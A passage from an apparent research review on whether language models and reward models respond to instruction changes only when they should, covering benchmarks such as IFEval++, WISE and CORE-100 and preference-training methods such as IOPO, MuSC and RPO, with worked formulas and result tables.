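| Bradley–Terry, hard chat | 58.9 | 69.2 | 65.8 |

Some of Crome's advantage depends on the model that rewrites the answers, which was Gemini 2.0 Flash in these results. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, the pairwise average was 85.2%, which halves the lead over RRM. The Gemma version was also better at ignoring harmless changes. On reWordBench, which rewrites RewardBench items without changing their meaning, it scored 67.9%, compared with 64.7% for RRM and 60.0% for standard training.

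Neutral pairs mattered more in Crome than ties did in RRM. Every version of Crome with any kind of neutral pair did better on average than a version with only sensitivity pairs. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best results came from neutral pairs made by rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content, so the two differed mainly in style.

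Crome's sensitivity pairs edit the answer and keep the question fixed, much like the edited hypotheses of Kaushik and colleagues, which did little to help with edited premises. Only the ties train the reward model on how changing the question can change the right preference, and they change the whole question. RewardBench also compares responses to the same prompt, so RRM's and Crome's gains on it don't show whether either method improves sensitivity to a single constraint. Ordinary accuracy is a poor substitute for testing that sensitivity. When Shen and colleagues raised consistency by more than ten points, accuracy rose by only one.

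## Do models change their answers when an instruction changes, and only then?

Judges and reward models receive a finished response, but a language model in use writes a new one for every prompt. Testing what it writes measures what users get and works with any model that returns text. But a failure then has more possible causes: the model may have missed the constraint, been unable to meet it, or reacted to an irrelevant change in wording.

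### Misleading and negated prompts

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, asked models whether one text entails another and varied the instruction around the two texts. Some instructions described the task ("Can we infer that ..."), while others described a different task ("is this a sports news?") or were irrelevant, such as a remark about boiling bonito flakes. After seeing a few labelled examples, models did as well with the bonito flakes as with a proper instruction, partly because the examples reveal the task under any instruction. Without examples, most models barely beat guessing. The exception was T0, a model trained on hundreds of prompts, but its smaller version did equally well with proper and misleading instructions.

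In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave people the same kinds of prompt as the models. People also ignored the irrelevant instructions and did the underlying task well, but they followed the misleading ones, and the models didn't. Ignoring an irrelevant instruction is therefore a success at invariance, and only the misleading instructions showed that the models lacked sensitivity.

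Negation is a cleaner test because it reverses the correct answer. Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, took 300 items from each of nine datasets and changed prompts such as "Generate the correct answer" to "Generate the incorrect answer". Larger models did better on the original prompts and worse on the negated ones, and the average of the two stayed near 50%.

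This pattern would arise if models overlooked the changed word. A model that picks the right option on a share *a* of the original prompts would pick the same options on the negated prompts and score 1 − *a*, so its average would be 50% whatever *a* is. Larger models may therefore have improved at the original task while still ignoring the changed word, rather than become worse at handling negation. Training on negated prompts raised scores on those prompts but lowered them on the originals. The best method's average was still 31.3 points below that of three 13-year-olds. The trend did not hold for all later models. *Beyond Positive Scaling* (2023) reports that performance on negation can fall with model size and then recover.

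Current models still often fail to change their answer when a question is negated. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) paired ordinary questions with negated ones, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", and kept the cases where the model had answered the original correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48.0% of those cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. In the rest, they repeated the answer that the negated question ruled out. The models were able to answer correctly, since almost any city other than Madrid would do in the Spain example. However, such questions are odd, and some readers might think "not" is a mistake. The open-weight models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

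A model can give the same answer with and without "not" even when the word affects its scores. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave six open-weight models sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ..." and compared the scores of two possible next words, one correct with "not" and the other correct without it. On the negated sentences, the models scored the correct word higher only 45% to 58% of the time. Yet inserting "not" moved the scores in the right direction, giving a positive four-cell difference, in 95% to 98% of pairs. The models nearly always registered the negation, but its effect was often too small to change which word scored higher.

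The researchers traced part of the problem to attention in later layers, which promoted words associated with the negated term. Disabling this attention raised accuracy on negated sentences to between 64% and 69%, though they picked the best layer for each model using the same sentences. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) similarly distinguishes understanding a negative instruction from complying with it, and treats partial suppression of the unwanted output as evidence of understanding.

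### IFEval++: ten related prompts

Models now do so well on IFEval that its scores barely distinguish them. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model that passes one IFEval prompt also passes close relatives of it, called cousin prompts. A pilot with Qwen3-8B varied the word limit in 48 prompts in steps of ten. Even a change from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could turn many passes into failures. Every answer that meets the first limit also meets the second, so the new task was no harder.

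Their benchmark, IFEval++, contains 541 groups of ten prompts. Each group has one IFEval prompt and nine cousins, three of each kind:

- A rephrasing keeps the task and constraints but changes the wording.
- A distractor adds a compatible constraint, such as a blank line between paragraphs. The rule checker still tests only the original constraints.
- A reconfiguration changes the constraint or the task. For example, a blog post of at least 400 words becomes one of around 450.

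A language model wrote the cousins, and GPT-5-mini checked them. GPT-5-mini was given the code that would later score the responses, so it could compare each request with what the code tested. Dong and colleagues tested this checker on prompts with deliberate errors. It caught 898 of 900 while they were refining it and 2,997 of 3,000 afterwards. It also flagged some of IFEval's own prompts. Many of these were flawed or ambiguous, and the researchers corrected them.

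The metric, reliable@k, is 1 for a group if the model passes all k prompts and 0 otherwise:

reliable@k = 1 if pass(y1) + … + pass(yk) = k, and 0 if not.

Here yj is the model's response to the j-th prompt. The benchmark score is the average over groups, and reliable@1 is ordinary accuracy.

For example, suppose one group has four prompts about Lisbon and another has four about Porto. Model A passes all four Lisbon prompts and two of the Porto prompts. Model B passes three in each group. Both pass six of eight, or 75%, but reliable@4 is 50% for A and 0% for B. For the same number of failures, reliable@4 is lower when they are spread across groups than when they are concentrated in one.

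Dong and colleagues tested 20 proprietary and 26 open-weight models. The fourth column below, calculated and added here for comparison, shows what reliable@10 would be if a model passed each cousin at its IFEval rate and its failures were independent.

| Model | IFEval accuracy | reliable@10 | If failures were independent | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 78.4 | 65.8 | 18.3% |
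| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 92.1 | 71.0 | 43.9 | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84.3 | 61.6 | 18.1 | 27.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 61.6 | 27.9 | 0.8 | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 22.2 | 0.4 | 61.8% |

Passing ten prompts is harder than passing one, so some fall was expected. All five models did much better than they would have if their failures were independent, because the failures cluster in the same groups. A model that passed either all or none of the prompts in each group would show no fall. The size of the fall alone is weak evidence of how much wording matters. The changes in rank are more informative. Gemma-3-27B came 17th among open-weight models on IFEval but 7th on reliable@10.

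GPT-5 passed the original prompt and all three cousins in 90.4% of groups when the cousins were rephrasings, 88.7% when they were reconfigurations and 86.5% when they were distractors. LLaMA-3.3-70B scored 88.9%, 80.6% and 80.0%. Rephrasing tests invariance, and these models nearly pass. Reconfigurations and distractors can make the task harder, as "around 450 words" is harder to hit than "at least 400". They also test sensitivity weakly, because a model could pass both of those prompts with the same 450-word post.

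Dong and colleagues tried several remedies, including predicting failures and choosing prompts accordingly. Qwen3-8B's stated confidence predicted failures only slightly better than chance (0.549 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A simple classifier that read the model's internal state before it answered reached 0.757.

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on additional cousin prompts raised its reliable@10 above 45%, while fine-tuning it on general instruction data slightly lowered its reliability. The cousin prompts also came from IFEval and were filtered only for exact matches with the test set, so the improvement may not extend to unfamiliar constraints. More reasoning usually helped, especially for GPT-5-mini, but it hurt Qwen3-32B.

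The most effective remedy was to sample several answers and keep one that passed. With three samples per prompt, Qwen3-4B outperformed LLaMA-3.3-70B with one, and the gains levelled off at around twelve. This works if code can check the constraint, but it doesn't make the model more sensitive to the prompt, since the selection happens after the model has written its answers.

### WISE: the same count in different words

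Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, isolated the effect of wording. In their test suite, WISE, each of 100 short tasks asks for exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The task, the count, the checker and the model's settings stay the same, and only the sentence that states the requirement changes. The table shows results for eleven models with three answers per prompt. (Two Gemini models scored near zero because of how the test collected their output, so the main analysis leaves them out.)

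| Wording | Exactly N words | Average error, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% | 0.67 |
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% | 0.71 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% | 0.83 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% | 0.91 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% | 1.00 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% | 2.96 |

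With the plain instruction, the models missed the count half the time, but by less than a word on average, so they had clearly registered the requested number and were miscounting. With the last wording, the average error was four times as large, so in many answers the number seems to have had little effect or the wrong effect.

Negation isn't the only cause, since the double negative in the first row did no harm. Zhan and colleagues also tried two affirmative variants on nine of the models. Compliance fell from 54.9% for the plain instruction to 48.2% for a longer version and 36.7% for one with the number at the end of the sentence. The "any number of words other than N" wording scored 33.8% on the same models, barely lower than the version that moved the number.

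Wording also affects compliance with other constraints, but not always in the same direction. When six models had to use a keyword exactly once, compliance fell from 77.4% with a positive instruction to 44.3% with an "avoid" version. Most of the new failures left the keyword out, which suggests that the models treated the instruction as a ban on the word. For a range of 8 to 12 words, compliance fell less, from 89.4% to 80.6%. When the answer had to be valid JSON (a structured data format) with no other text, compliance was highest with the "avoid" version, at 20.6% compared with 13.1% for the positive version.

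Wording also changed which model looked best. The wording "Use no word count except N" reversed the order of 24.1% of model pairs and moved Claude Opus 4.8 from first place to fifth. The instructions were not ambiguous enough to explain this. Five people judged whether each of the six wordings in the table required exactly N words, and for each wording at least 90% of the judgments were yes. All five also said yes for "Your answer should have no length other than N words", yet that wording lowered compliance by 12.2 points.

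Scoring rules can make models look more sensitive to prompt wording than they are. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies to rigid rules for extracting answers, which reject valid answers in an unexpected format. Scores varied much less when an LLM judge marked the answers. WISE counts headings and introductory phrases as part of the answer, so a wording that leads a model to add a heading lowers its score even if the rest of the answer has the right length. This could explain some near misses, but probably not the missing keywords.

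### CORE-100: a constraint that one fact switches on or off

WISE tests whether behaviour stays the same when it should, and the CORE-100 benchmark tests whether it changes when it should. Each scenario by Li and colleagues offers two actions, and an unstated constraint rules out the more tempting one until a small edit removes the constraint. The model only has to answer A or B, so it can't fail by miscounting or writing badly, but it needs some knowledge of the world to infer the constraint.

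Let pA be the probability that a model chooses the cautious action when the constraint applies, and pR the probability that it does so after the constraint has gone. Selectivity is the difference:

S = pA − pR.

Selectivity is 0 for a model that always chooses the same action and 1 for a perfect model. People chose the cautious action in 96.5% of ratings when the constraint applied and 9.8% when it didn't, so their selectivity was 0.867. This somewhat overstates human selectivity, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to select scenarios on which people agreed. The model results come from seven answers to each prompt.

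| Model | Cautious when constraint applies (pA) | Cautious when it doesn't (pR) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 |
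| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

An ordinary benchmark would contain only the scenarios where the constraint applies and would report pA. On that measure Claude Opus 4.6 is perfect. Its errors all lie on the other side, where it kept to the cautious action in 19 scenarios that no longer called for it. All ten models made this error more often than they missed a constraint. To compare the two kinds of score, Li and colleagues put selectivity on the scale of ordinary accuracy as (1 + S)/2, the average of the accuracies on the two versions. The amount by which pA overstates it is

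pA − (1 + S)/2 = ½ [ pR − (1 − pA) ],

which is half the difference between the two error rates. For GPT-5.4 that is 0.11.

Models missed constraints most often in scenarios where an object has to be at the destination, as the car does at the car wash. pA averaged 0.73 for this type of scenario and at least 0.92 for every other type. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

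Paired testing can also reveal harm from prompting fixes. Li and colleagues tested three such prompts on four models, including one that asked the model to list the conditions that must hold for the goal to succeed. Only one of the twelve combinations improved selectivity by a statistically reliable amount, and the gain was 0.041. A further prompt told the model to imagine that the most obvious resource was unavailable. With DeepSeek R1 this hardly affected pA, so a benchmark without the second half of each pair would have recorded no harm. But selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53, because the model now chose the cautious action about 43% of the time when the constraint was absent, up from 12%.

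LLM judges can make the same error when they grade such pairs. GPT-5.4 graded 480 answers, first with a note describing the constraint and then with only the question and the correct answer. With the note, it graded 95 of 96 correct answers to the constraint-free versions as wrong. It made no errors without the note. A judge should therefore see only the version of the instruction that the model answered.

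### SustainScore: a constraint the answer already met

Adding a constraint can also damage the rest of the answer. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* measures this with SustainScore, the share of previously solved tasks that a model still solves after the test adds five constraints to the prompt, whether or not it obeys them. The tasks cover mathematics, question answering and programming. The test extracts the constraints from the model's own correct answer, one each on length, keywords, method, style and structure, so that answer would still be correct and would meet all five.

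Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, retaining 96.7% of its solutions in mathematics, 85.0% in question answering and 92.6% in programming. GPT-4.1-mini scored 90.9% on IFEval but retained only 50.8% of its programming solutions. Models could obey constraints without solving the task. When eight models had to include between 1 and 16 keywords in their solutions to mathematics problems, they met over 94% of those constraints but solved only 84% of the problems.

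Some of this loss isn't due to constraints. The tasks a model has solved once include some that it solved by luck, and it may fail those on any new prompt. As a control, the researchers tested six models on mathematics problems rewritten to be as long as the constrained versions, but without added constraints. The models retained 92.6% to 97.9% of their solutions, which the researchers call a negligible drop. With constraints, they retained 86.5% to 91.3%. For five of the six models, the rewrite alone produced about half of the loss or more. Constraints lowered retention on mathematics by a further 3 to 8 points.

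That further loss may have several causes. The researchers examined 50 failures and found both faulty reasoning and correct solutions in the wrong form, such as a missing unit. Models also attended more to the constraint text when they failed than when they succeeded, although the extra attention may result from their difficulty with the problem rather than cause it. Fewer answers satisfy a constrained prompt than the original, so a valid one is harder to find, even though one is known to exist.

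### Why a paraphrase can change the answer

A model doesn't reduce two prompts with the same meaning to a common form before answering. Each prompt produces its own hidden state, a long list of numbers from which the model calculates the probability of the next token. Liu and Chu approximate the effect of a small difference between two hidden states, h0 and h1, as

log π(y | h1) − log π(y | h0) ≈ g · (h1 − h0),

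where y is the next token and g is the gradient, which measures how strongly its log-probability responds to each number in the hidden state. The change can't exceed the length of g times the distance between the states. (This is the bound described earlier.) In Llama-3.2-3B, that distance grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last, so the network moved the paraphrases apart instead of bringing them together. When Liu and Chu forced the two states to match at one layer, the model became less sensitive to wording, which supports the explanation. Typing errors moved the states further than changes in spacing or punctuation did, and paraphrases moved them least. Their models had at most 4 billion parameters, so the sizes of these effects may differ in larger ones.

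A small shift in probability can have a large effect on the text. Suppose a model starting a description of Lisbon assigns 51% probability to one first word and 49% to another, and always picks the likelier one. A paraphrase of the prompt that shifts the log-odds by 0.05 toward the second word reverses the choice, and the rest of the description depends on that word. One version might end at 48 words and the other at 53. If the limit is 50, the model passes on one prompt and fails on the other, although the limit influenced both answers equally.

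Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for effects of prompt changes that don't show in the model's answer. They split a model's score for the correct option in a multiple-choice question into contributions from combinations of words, such as "NOT" with "lay eggs". They then made trivial changes to the template, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". Even when the model chose the same option, most of the large contributions reversed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. So a model can pass an invariance pair even when the change considerably alters how it computes its answer, and it may fail a different pair.

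Across 50 open-weight models, Qin and colleagues found less of this instability in larger models, in models with instruction training, and when the prompt included examples. These factors mainly stabilised combinations of a few words, which were already the most stable, and did little for combinations of many words.

### Separating missed constraints from unwanted sensitivity

The tests support different conclusions because they change different things.

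| Test | What changes | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Negated questions (Yoon and colleagues) | One word that reverses the answer | A missed constraint, or one registered too weakly to change the answer |
| CORE-100, constraint applies | One fact | A missed constraint, or missing knowledge about the situation |
| CORE-100, constraint removed | The same fact | A constraint applied where it doesn't belong |
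| WISE | Wording only | Unwanted sensitivity |
| IFEval++, rephrasings | Wording only | Unwanted sensitivity if the model passes the original |
| IFEval++, other cousins | A constraint or the task | Any of these, or a harder task |
| SustainScore | Constraints that an earlier answer met | Interference, a harder task or an effect of wording |

The ambiguous tests could separate these causes if they recorded how much each answer changed as well as whether it passed. In WISE, for instance, researchers could give a model the same task with a target of 5 words and then 12, and repeat this for every wording. If the answers grow by about seven words under one wording, the model has registered the number, even if it often misses the exact count. If they hardly grow under another, the model has not registered the number when it is worded that way.

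## Can preference training on instruction pairs improve constraint following?

Flipped learning is an early method related to training on instruction pairs. In *Guess the Instruction! Flipped Learning Makes Language Models Stronger Zero-Shot Learners*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave a model an input and a label, such as a film review and the word "positive", and trained it to generate the instruction. To answer a new question, the model picked the label that made the instruction most probable.

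In early experiments, the model generated the instruction whether or not the label was right. The input probably gave the task away, since a film review suggests a question about sentiment whatever label follows it. Ye and colleagues suspected shortcut learning, and they added a penalty for generating the instruction after a wrong label. For each word w of the instruction, the penalty is

−log( 1 − P(w | input, wrong label, earlier words) ),

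which grows as the model makes the word more probable. With this penalty, a model of 3 billion parameters averaged 48.6% on 14 unfamiliar tasks. A model trained on the same datasets in the usual direction, from instruction to label, averaged 43.8%. Matching examples alone had not taught the model to use the label. It also needed mismatches.

### The IOPO loss

IOPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, puts matches and mismatches into one loss. Let h(x, y) be the reward that DPO uses, β log [π(y | x) / πref(y | x)]. For prompts x1 and x2 with responses y1 and y2, the DPO margins are

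m1 = h(x1, y1) − h(x1, y2) and m2 = h(x2, y2) − h(x2, y1).

Zhang and colleagues apply the Bradley–Terry model to the matching and mismatching cells as two groups, giving each group a strength equal to the exponential of its total reward:

P(matches preferred) = exp[r(x1, y1) + r(x2, y2)] / ( exp[r(x1, y1) + r(x2, y2)] + exp[r(x1, y2) + r(x2, y1)] ).

Dividing the top and bottom by the first exponential gives σ(D), where D is the four-cell difference. The Z(x) terms cancel, so h can replace r. D is then m1 + m2, and the loss is

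−log σ(m1 + m2).

The paper describes this loss as a combination of "output" preferences, which compare responses to one prompt, and "input" preferences, which compare prompts for one response. The input margins are

n1 = h(x1, y1) − h(x2, y1) and n2 = h(x2, y2) − h(x1, y2).

But m1 + m2 and n1 + n2 contain the same four terms with the same signs. The published formula adds all four margins and halves the total, which gives D again. Adding input preferences to the output preferences for both prompts therefore contributes nothing new. What sets IOPO apart from ordinary DPO on the same data is that it adds the margins before applying the logistic function. Two separate DPO losses would give

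−log σ(m1) − log σ(m2).

Suppose that m1 is 4 but m2 is −1, so the model has moved towards the wrong response under x2. The separate losses put a weight of σ(1) = 0.73 on raising m2 and only σ(−4) = 0.02 on raising m1. IOPO uses the sum of the margins, which is 3, and gives each margin a weight of σ(−3) = 0.05. A large margin under one prompt can therefore weaken the correction of a failure under the other.

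An equal bonus for the longer response under both prompts cancels in D, so it doesn't affect the IOPO loss. For a given total margin, the sum of two separate DPO losses is smallest when the two margins are equal, so training on them discourages such a bonus.

At the start of training, however, IOPO, two DPO losses and two losses built from n1 and n2 all have the same gradient over a complete pair. The model is still identical to its reference, so every h is zero and every margin has a weight of ½. The gradients differ only as the margins grow.

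### What IOPO gained, and where the gains came from

Zhang and colleagues built TRACE, a training set of 119,345 instructions with an average of 4.36 constraints each. They trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on preference data derived from it, then tested them on TRACE's test set and three outside benchmarks: IFEval, CFBench and ComplexBench. GPT-4o graded the models' responses on TRACE and CFBench.

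For the ordinary DPO baseline, a larger model deliberately wrote a worse answer to pair with each good one, so the responses differed from IOPO's. DPO and IOPO therefore differ in both data and loss. Two reduced versions of IOPO help separate these effects, because each uses IOPO's data with only one kind of margin. The averages below are calculated from the published results and cover all eight reported scores.

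| Training | Qwen2-7B, strict IFEval | Qwen2-7B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, strict IFEval | Llama-3.1-8B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 51.6 | 58.5 | 74.3 | 61.3 |
| DPO with deliberately worsened responses | 52.7 | 63.9 | 71.5 | 69.5 |
| Fixed response, two prompts (n1, n2) | 55.1 | 64.6 | 77.3 | 70.7 |
| Fixed prompt, two responses (m1, m2) | 56.7 | 65.2 | 77.9 | 70.6 |
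| Full IOPO | 59.9 | 66.7 | 78.2 | 72.0 |

The fixed-response row most directly tests whether comparing prompts can train a model, and it shows that it can. Qwen2-7B's strict IFEval score rose from 51.6% to 55.1%, even though this version omits the Z(x) terms that ought to correct for differences between prompts. But comparing prompts did no better than comparing responses, which gave 56.7%. On Llama, the two versions scored almost the same. IFEval has 541 prompts, so each Qwen score has a standard error of about two points, and the 1.6-point difference between the reduced versions is too small to show which is better.

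Most of IOPO's gain over ordinary DPO on IFEval came from the data. With Qwen, IOPO beat DPO by 7.2 points, of which 4.0 came from switching to IOPO's responses while still comparing them under one prompt at a time. With Llama, that switch accounted for 6.4 of the 6.7 points. Ordinary DPO also lowered Llama's IFEval score, so IOPO beat the untrained model by only 3.9 points. Averaged over all the benchmarks, the new data account for a little under half of IOPO's lead over DPO, and the combined loss accounts for the rest.

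Zhang and colleagues also ran an equal-token comparison to check that IOPO's gains didn't come simply from training on more text. They gave DPO two comparisons per instruction pair, y1 over y2 under x1 and y2 over y1 under x2, the same comparisons as in the fixed-prompt row. The extra data improved Qwen's IFEval scores but lowered some CFBench scores, and IOPO still scored higher. They conclude that its advantage comes from modelling constraints better. But both methods train on all four cells, so this comparison tests only how the margins are combined. If both used the same number of examples per batch, DPO would have made twice as many updates, each on half as much text, which could explain some of the difference.

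IOPO needs about twice the memory of DPO because it processes four prompt-response combinations at once. Training took 34.3 hours, compared with 26.3 for DPO and 14.5 for supervised fine-tuning, which trains on good answers alone. A reduced version keeps half of the formula, 2h(x1, y1) − h(x1, y2) − h(x2, y1). It uses about 1.5 times DPO's memory and scored 0.48 points below full IOPO on average. The Z(x) terms don't cancel in this version, so it works somewhat better than you would expect from the theory.

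### MuSC: a worse response from a shorter prompt

IOPO depends on a 72-billion-parameter model to edit the prompts and write the responses. In *MuSC* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the model being trained does this itself. It splits an instruction into constraints, drops 30% of them at random (but never the first, which often defines the task), and answers both the full and the shortened prompt. DPO then trains the model to prefer the answer to the full prompt, with that prompt as context.

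One example instruction is "Describe Lisbon in under 50 words, without commas, and mention its trams". Without the word limit, the model may write 120 words about trams with no commas. That becomes the rejected answer, and it is realistic to train against because it resembles the mistake of a model that overlooked the limit.

MuSC uses only one row of the four-cell table. This suits deletions because the answer to the full prompt remains acceptable under the shortened one. But the method doesn't check that the rejected answer breaks the dropped constraint. If the model happens to write 40 words without being asked to, both answers comply, and the model learns from a difference unrelated to the limit.

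Huang and colleagues also weight each word by how uncertain the model is at that point under the two prompts. A later method, Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation, takes its whole training signal from such comparisons. The table shows results from about 2,000 existing instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-corrected win rates.

| Model | CFBench, all constraints met | FollowBench, all constraints met | ComplexBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
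|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before → after | 24 → 30 | 62.4 → 66.9 | 61.5 → 64.7 | 21.1 → 23.7 |
| Qwen2-7B, before → after | 36 → 44 | 59.8 → 62.7 | 67.2 → 70.0 | 15.5 → 20.3 |

None of the training instructions came from these benchmarks, so the gains are evidence of transfer. The gains also didn't require a stronger model. Under self-rewarding training, an alternative in which the model grades several of its own answers and learns from the ranking, Llama's FollowBench score fell slightly, to 60.9%. That method compares answers to the same prompt, which may differ too little in which constraints they meet.

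### Reverse Preference Optimization: changing the prompt to fit the response

Language models rarely satisfy every constraint in a long list. Pyatkin and colleagues sampled responses to prompts with up to five constraints from five models of 8 to 405 billion parameters, and the models met all the constraints only 6% to 26% of the time. Preference data therefore often contain pairs in which the preferred response breaks constraints that the rejected one obeys, and training on these pairs teaches the model to break those constraints.

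Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, fix this by editing the prompt. Their method, RPO, reverses every constraint that the preferred response failed. Suppose the Lisbon prompt asks for under 50 words, no commas and a mention of the trams, and the model has written two answers:

- Answer A has 35 words, contains commas and mentions the trams.
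- Answer B has 120 words, contains no commas and mentions the trams.

Answer A breaks only "no commas" and answer B breaks only "under 50 words", so their scores are equal and give ordinary DPO no preference to train on. RPO changes "no commas" to "at least one comma", so A now meets every constraint and B breaks two. It then returns to the original prompt and changes "under 50 words" to "50 words or more", which makes B the answer that meets every constraint and A the one that breaks two.

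The result is a complete four-cell table, with each answer right under one prompt and wrong under the other. RPO applies a separate DPO loss to each row and requires a larger margin when the responses differ on more constraints:

−log σ( m − γg ),

where m is the DPO margin, g is the number of constraints on which the responses differ, and γ is 0.05. In the Lisbon example g is 2, so the prompts differ in two constraints and don't form a minimal pair.

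The researchers tested RPO on two conversation benchmarks. SysBench resembles the training data, while Multi-IF extends IFEval to three turns and is a better test of transfer.

| Model | SysBench: untrained | DPO | RPO | Multi-IF: untrained | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1 | 62.5 | 67.1 | 66.6 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 70.6 | 77.8 | 75.6 | 75.9 | 78.2 |
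| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 59.5 | 63.1 | 63.2 | 63.1 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.6 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 75.2 | 76.1 | 78.4 |

On Multi-IF, DPO hardly helped, while RPO raised every model's score by about three points. Extra data don't explain RPO's advantage, since on SysBench Llama-3.1-8B met all constraints in 70.9% of turns after training on 5,000 RPO comparisons, but in only 66.8% after 20,000 DPO comparisons. The required margin, γ, accounts for a smaller part of the gain. With γ set to zero, the 8B model still averaged 65.5 on SysBench and 68.1 on Multi-IF.

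Even so, these results don't show that the contrast between prompts caused the improvement, because RPO also removes the contradictory examples. In ordinary sampling, the better response was at least as good as the other on every constraint in only 63% of cases. Training on just one of the two rewritten prompts would keep the cleaner labels and remove the contrast, but Huang and colleagues don't report such a test.

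In one experiment, the researchers trained on 5,000 comparisons in which the responses differed on one constraint, on two, or on at least three. Full compliance per turn on SysBench was 67.7%, 70.3% and 69.9%, respectively, so the one-constraint set, which is closest to a minimal pair, did worst. They attribute this to errors by the LLM judge that labelled the responses. If two responses differ on one constraint and the judge gets that constraint wrong, the comparison is uninformative or reversed, whereas a comparison with three differences can still be ranked correctly despite one mistake. Minimal pairs therefore need a more reliable judge than pairs that differ on more constraints.

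Most of the reversals were sound. In a manual check of 500, 85.2% were perfect, 4.0% were acceptable, 8.4% were bad, and 2.4% involved constraints with no clear opposite, such as writing for high-school girls. A typical bad reversal turned "must end with an exclamation mark" into "must end with a period", though an answer ending in a question mark breaks both. The instructions for making reversals also wrongly list "at most three" keywords as the opposite of "at least three", since an answer with exactly three satisfies both.

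### Why did reversed constraints do badly in MuSC?

MuSC also tested reversing constraints and reports that it hurt performance. Instead of dropping constraints, this version had the model write their opposites or substitute unrelated ones, and used the answers to those prompts as the rejected responses.

| Source of the rejected response | Llama-3-8B, CFBench | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2-7B, CFBench | Qwen2-7B, AlpacaEval 2 |
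|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24 | 21.1 | 36 | 15.5 |
| Constraint dropped | 34 | 23.4 | 43 | 19.3 |
| Constraint reversed | 28 | 18.9 | 37 | 17.8 |
| Constraint substituted | 28 | 20.5 | 39 | 19.1 |

"Hurt" here mostly means that reversal helped less than dropping did. Reversal still beat no training on CFBench for both models and on AlpacaEval 2 for Qwen. It did worse than no training only on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama.

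According to Huang and colleagues, the results are weaker because an answer to a reversed prompt is too different from anything the model would write for the original. If the original prompt asks for a mention of Lisbon's trams, a model that overlooks the request may leave them out, but it won't carefully avoid them. Training can then widen the DPO margin by making an already unlikely answer even less likely, without changing the answers the model actually gives.

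RPO avoids this because it samples both responses from the original prompt and reverses constraints only afterwards. Both responses are ordinary attempts at the same task, and the reversal changes only which constraints they satisfy. This may also be why larger differences helped RPO but not MuSC. In RPO, a large difference means two ordinary answers meet different constraints, while in MuSC it means the rejected answer followed a very different prompt.

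IOPO and MuSC both use responses written for an edited prompt. IOPO keeps that prompt in the loss, so the model also learns when the unusual response is right. MuSC, which edits prompts by reversing constraints, discards the reversed prompt and uses its response only as a negative example. This difference is the most likely way to reconcile the findings, though nobody seems to have tested it. The obvious experiment would be to add training pairs to MuSC that keep the reversed prompt and prefer the response written for it.

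The quality of the reversals may also matter. MuSC used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to write them, and the paper doesn't give an error rate that can be compared with RPO's.

### Cross-Relational Preference Learning: sampling every region

RPO's reversals are meant to produce instruction pairs with no acceptable responses in common. Cross-Relational Preference Learning (CRPL) also covers pairs where one instruction's acceptable responses include all of the other's, and pairs where the two sets partly overlap. To produce each relation, CRPL's developers, Li and colleagues (not the group behind CORE-100), had the language model DeepSeek V3.1 edit one checkable constraint at a time.

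They then sampled responses from every region of the two sets. For the overlapping limits "30 to 60 words" and "50 to 90 words", the comparisons among responses of 40, 55 and 80 words are:

| Prompt | Preferred over the 80-word response | Preferred over the 40-word response |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 60 words | 40 words, 55 words | – |
| 50 to 90 words | – | 80 words, 55 words |

The 55-word response is preferred under both prompts, so the model is trained on a case where editing a constraint doesn't reverse the preference. But CRPL doesn't include ties, so the training data doesn't record that the 40-word and 55-word responses are equally acceptable under the first prompt.

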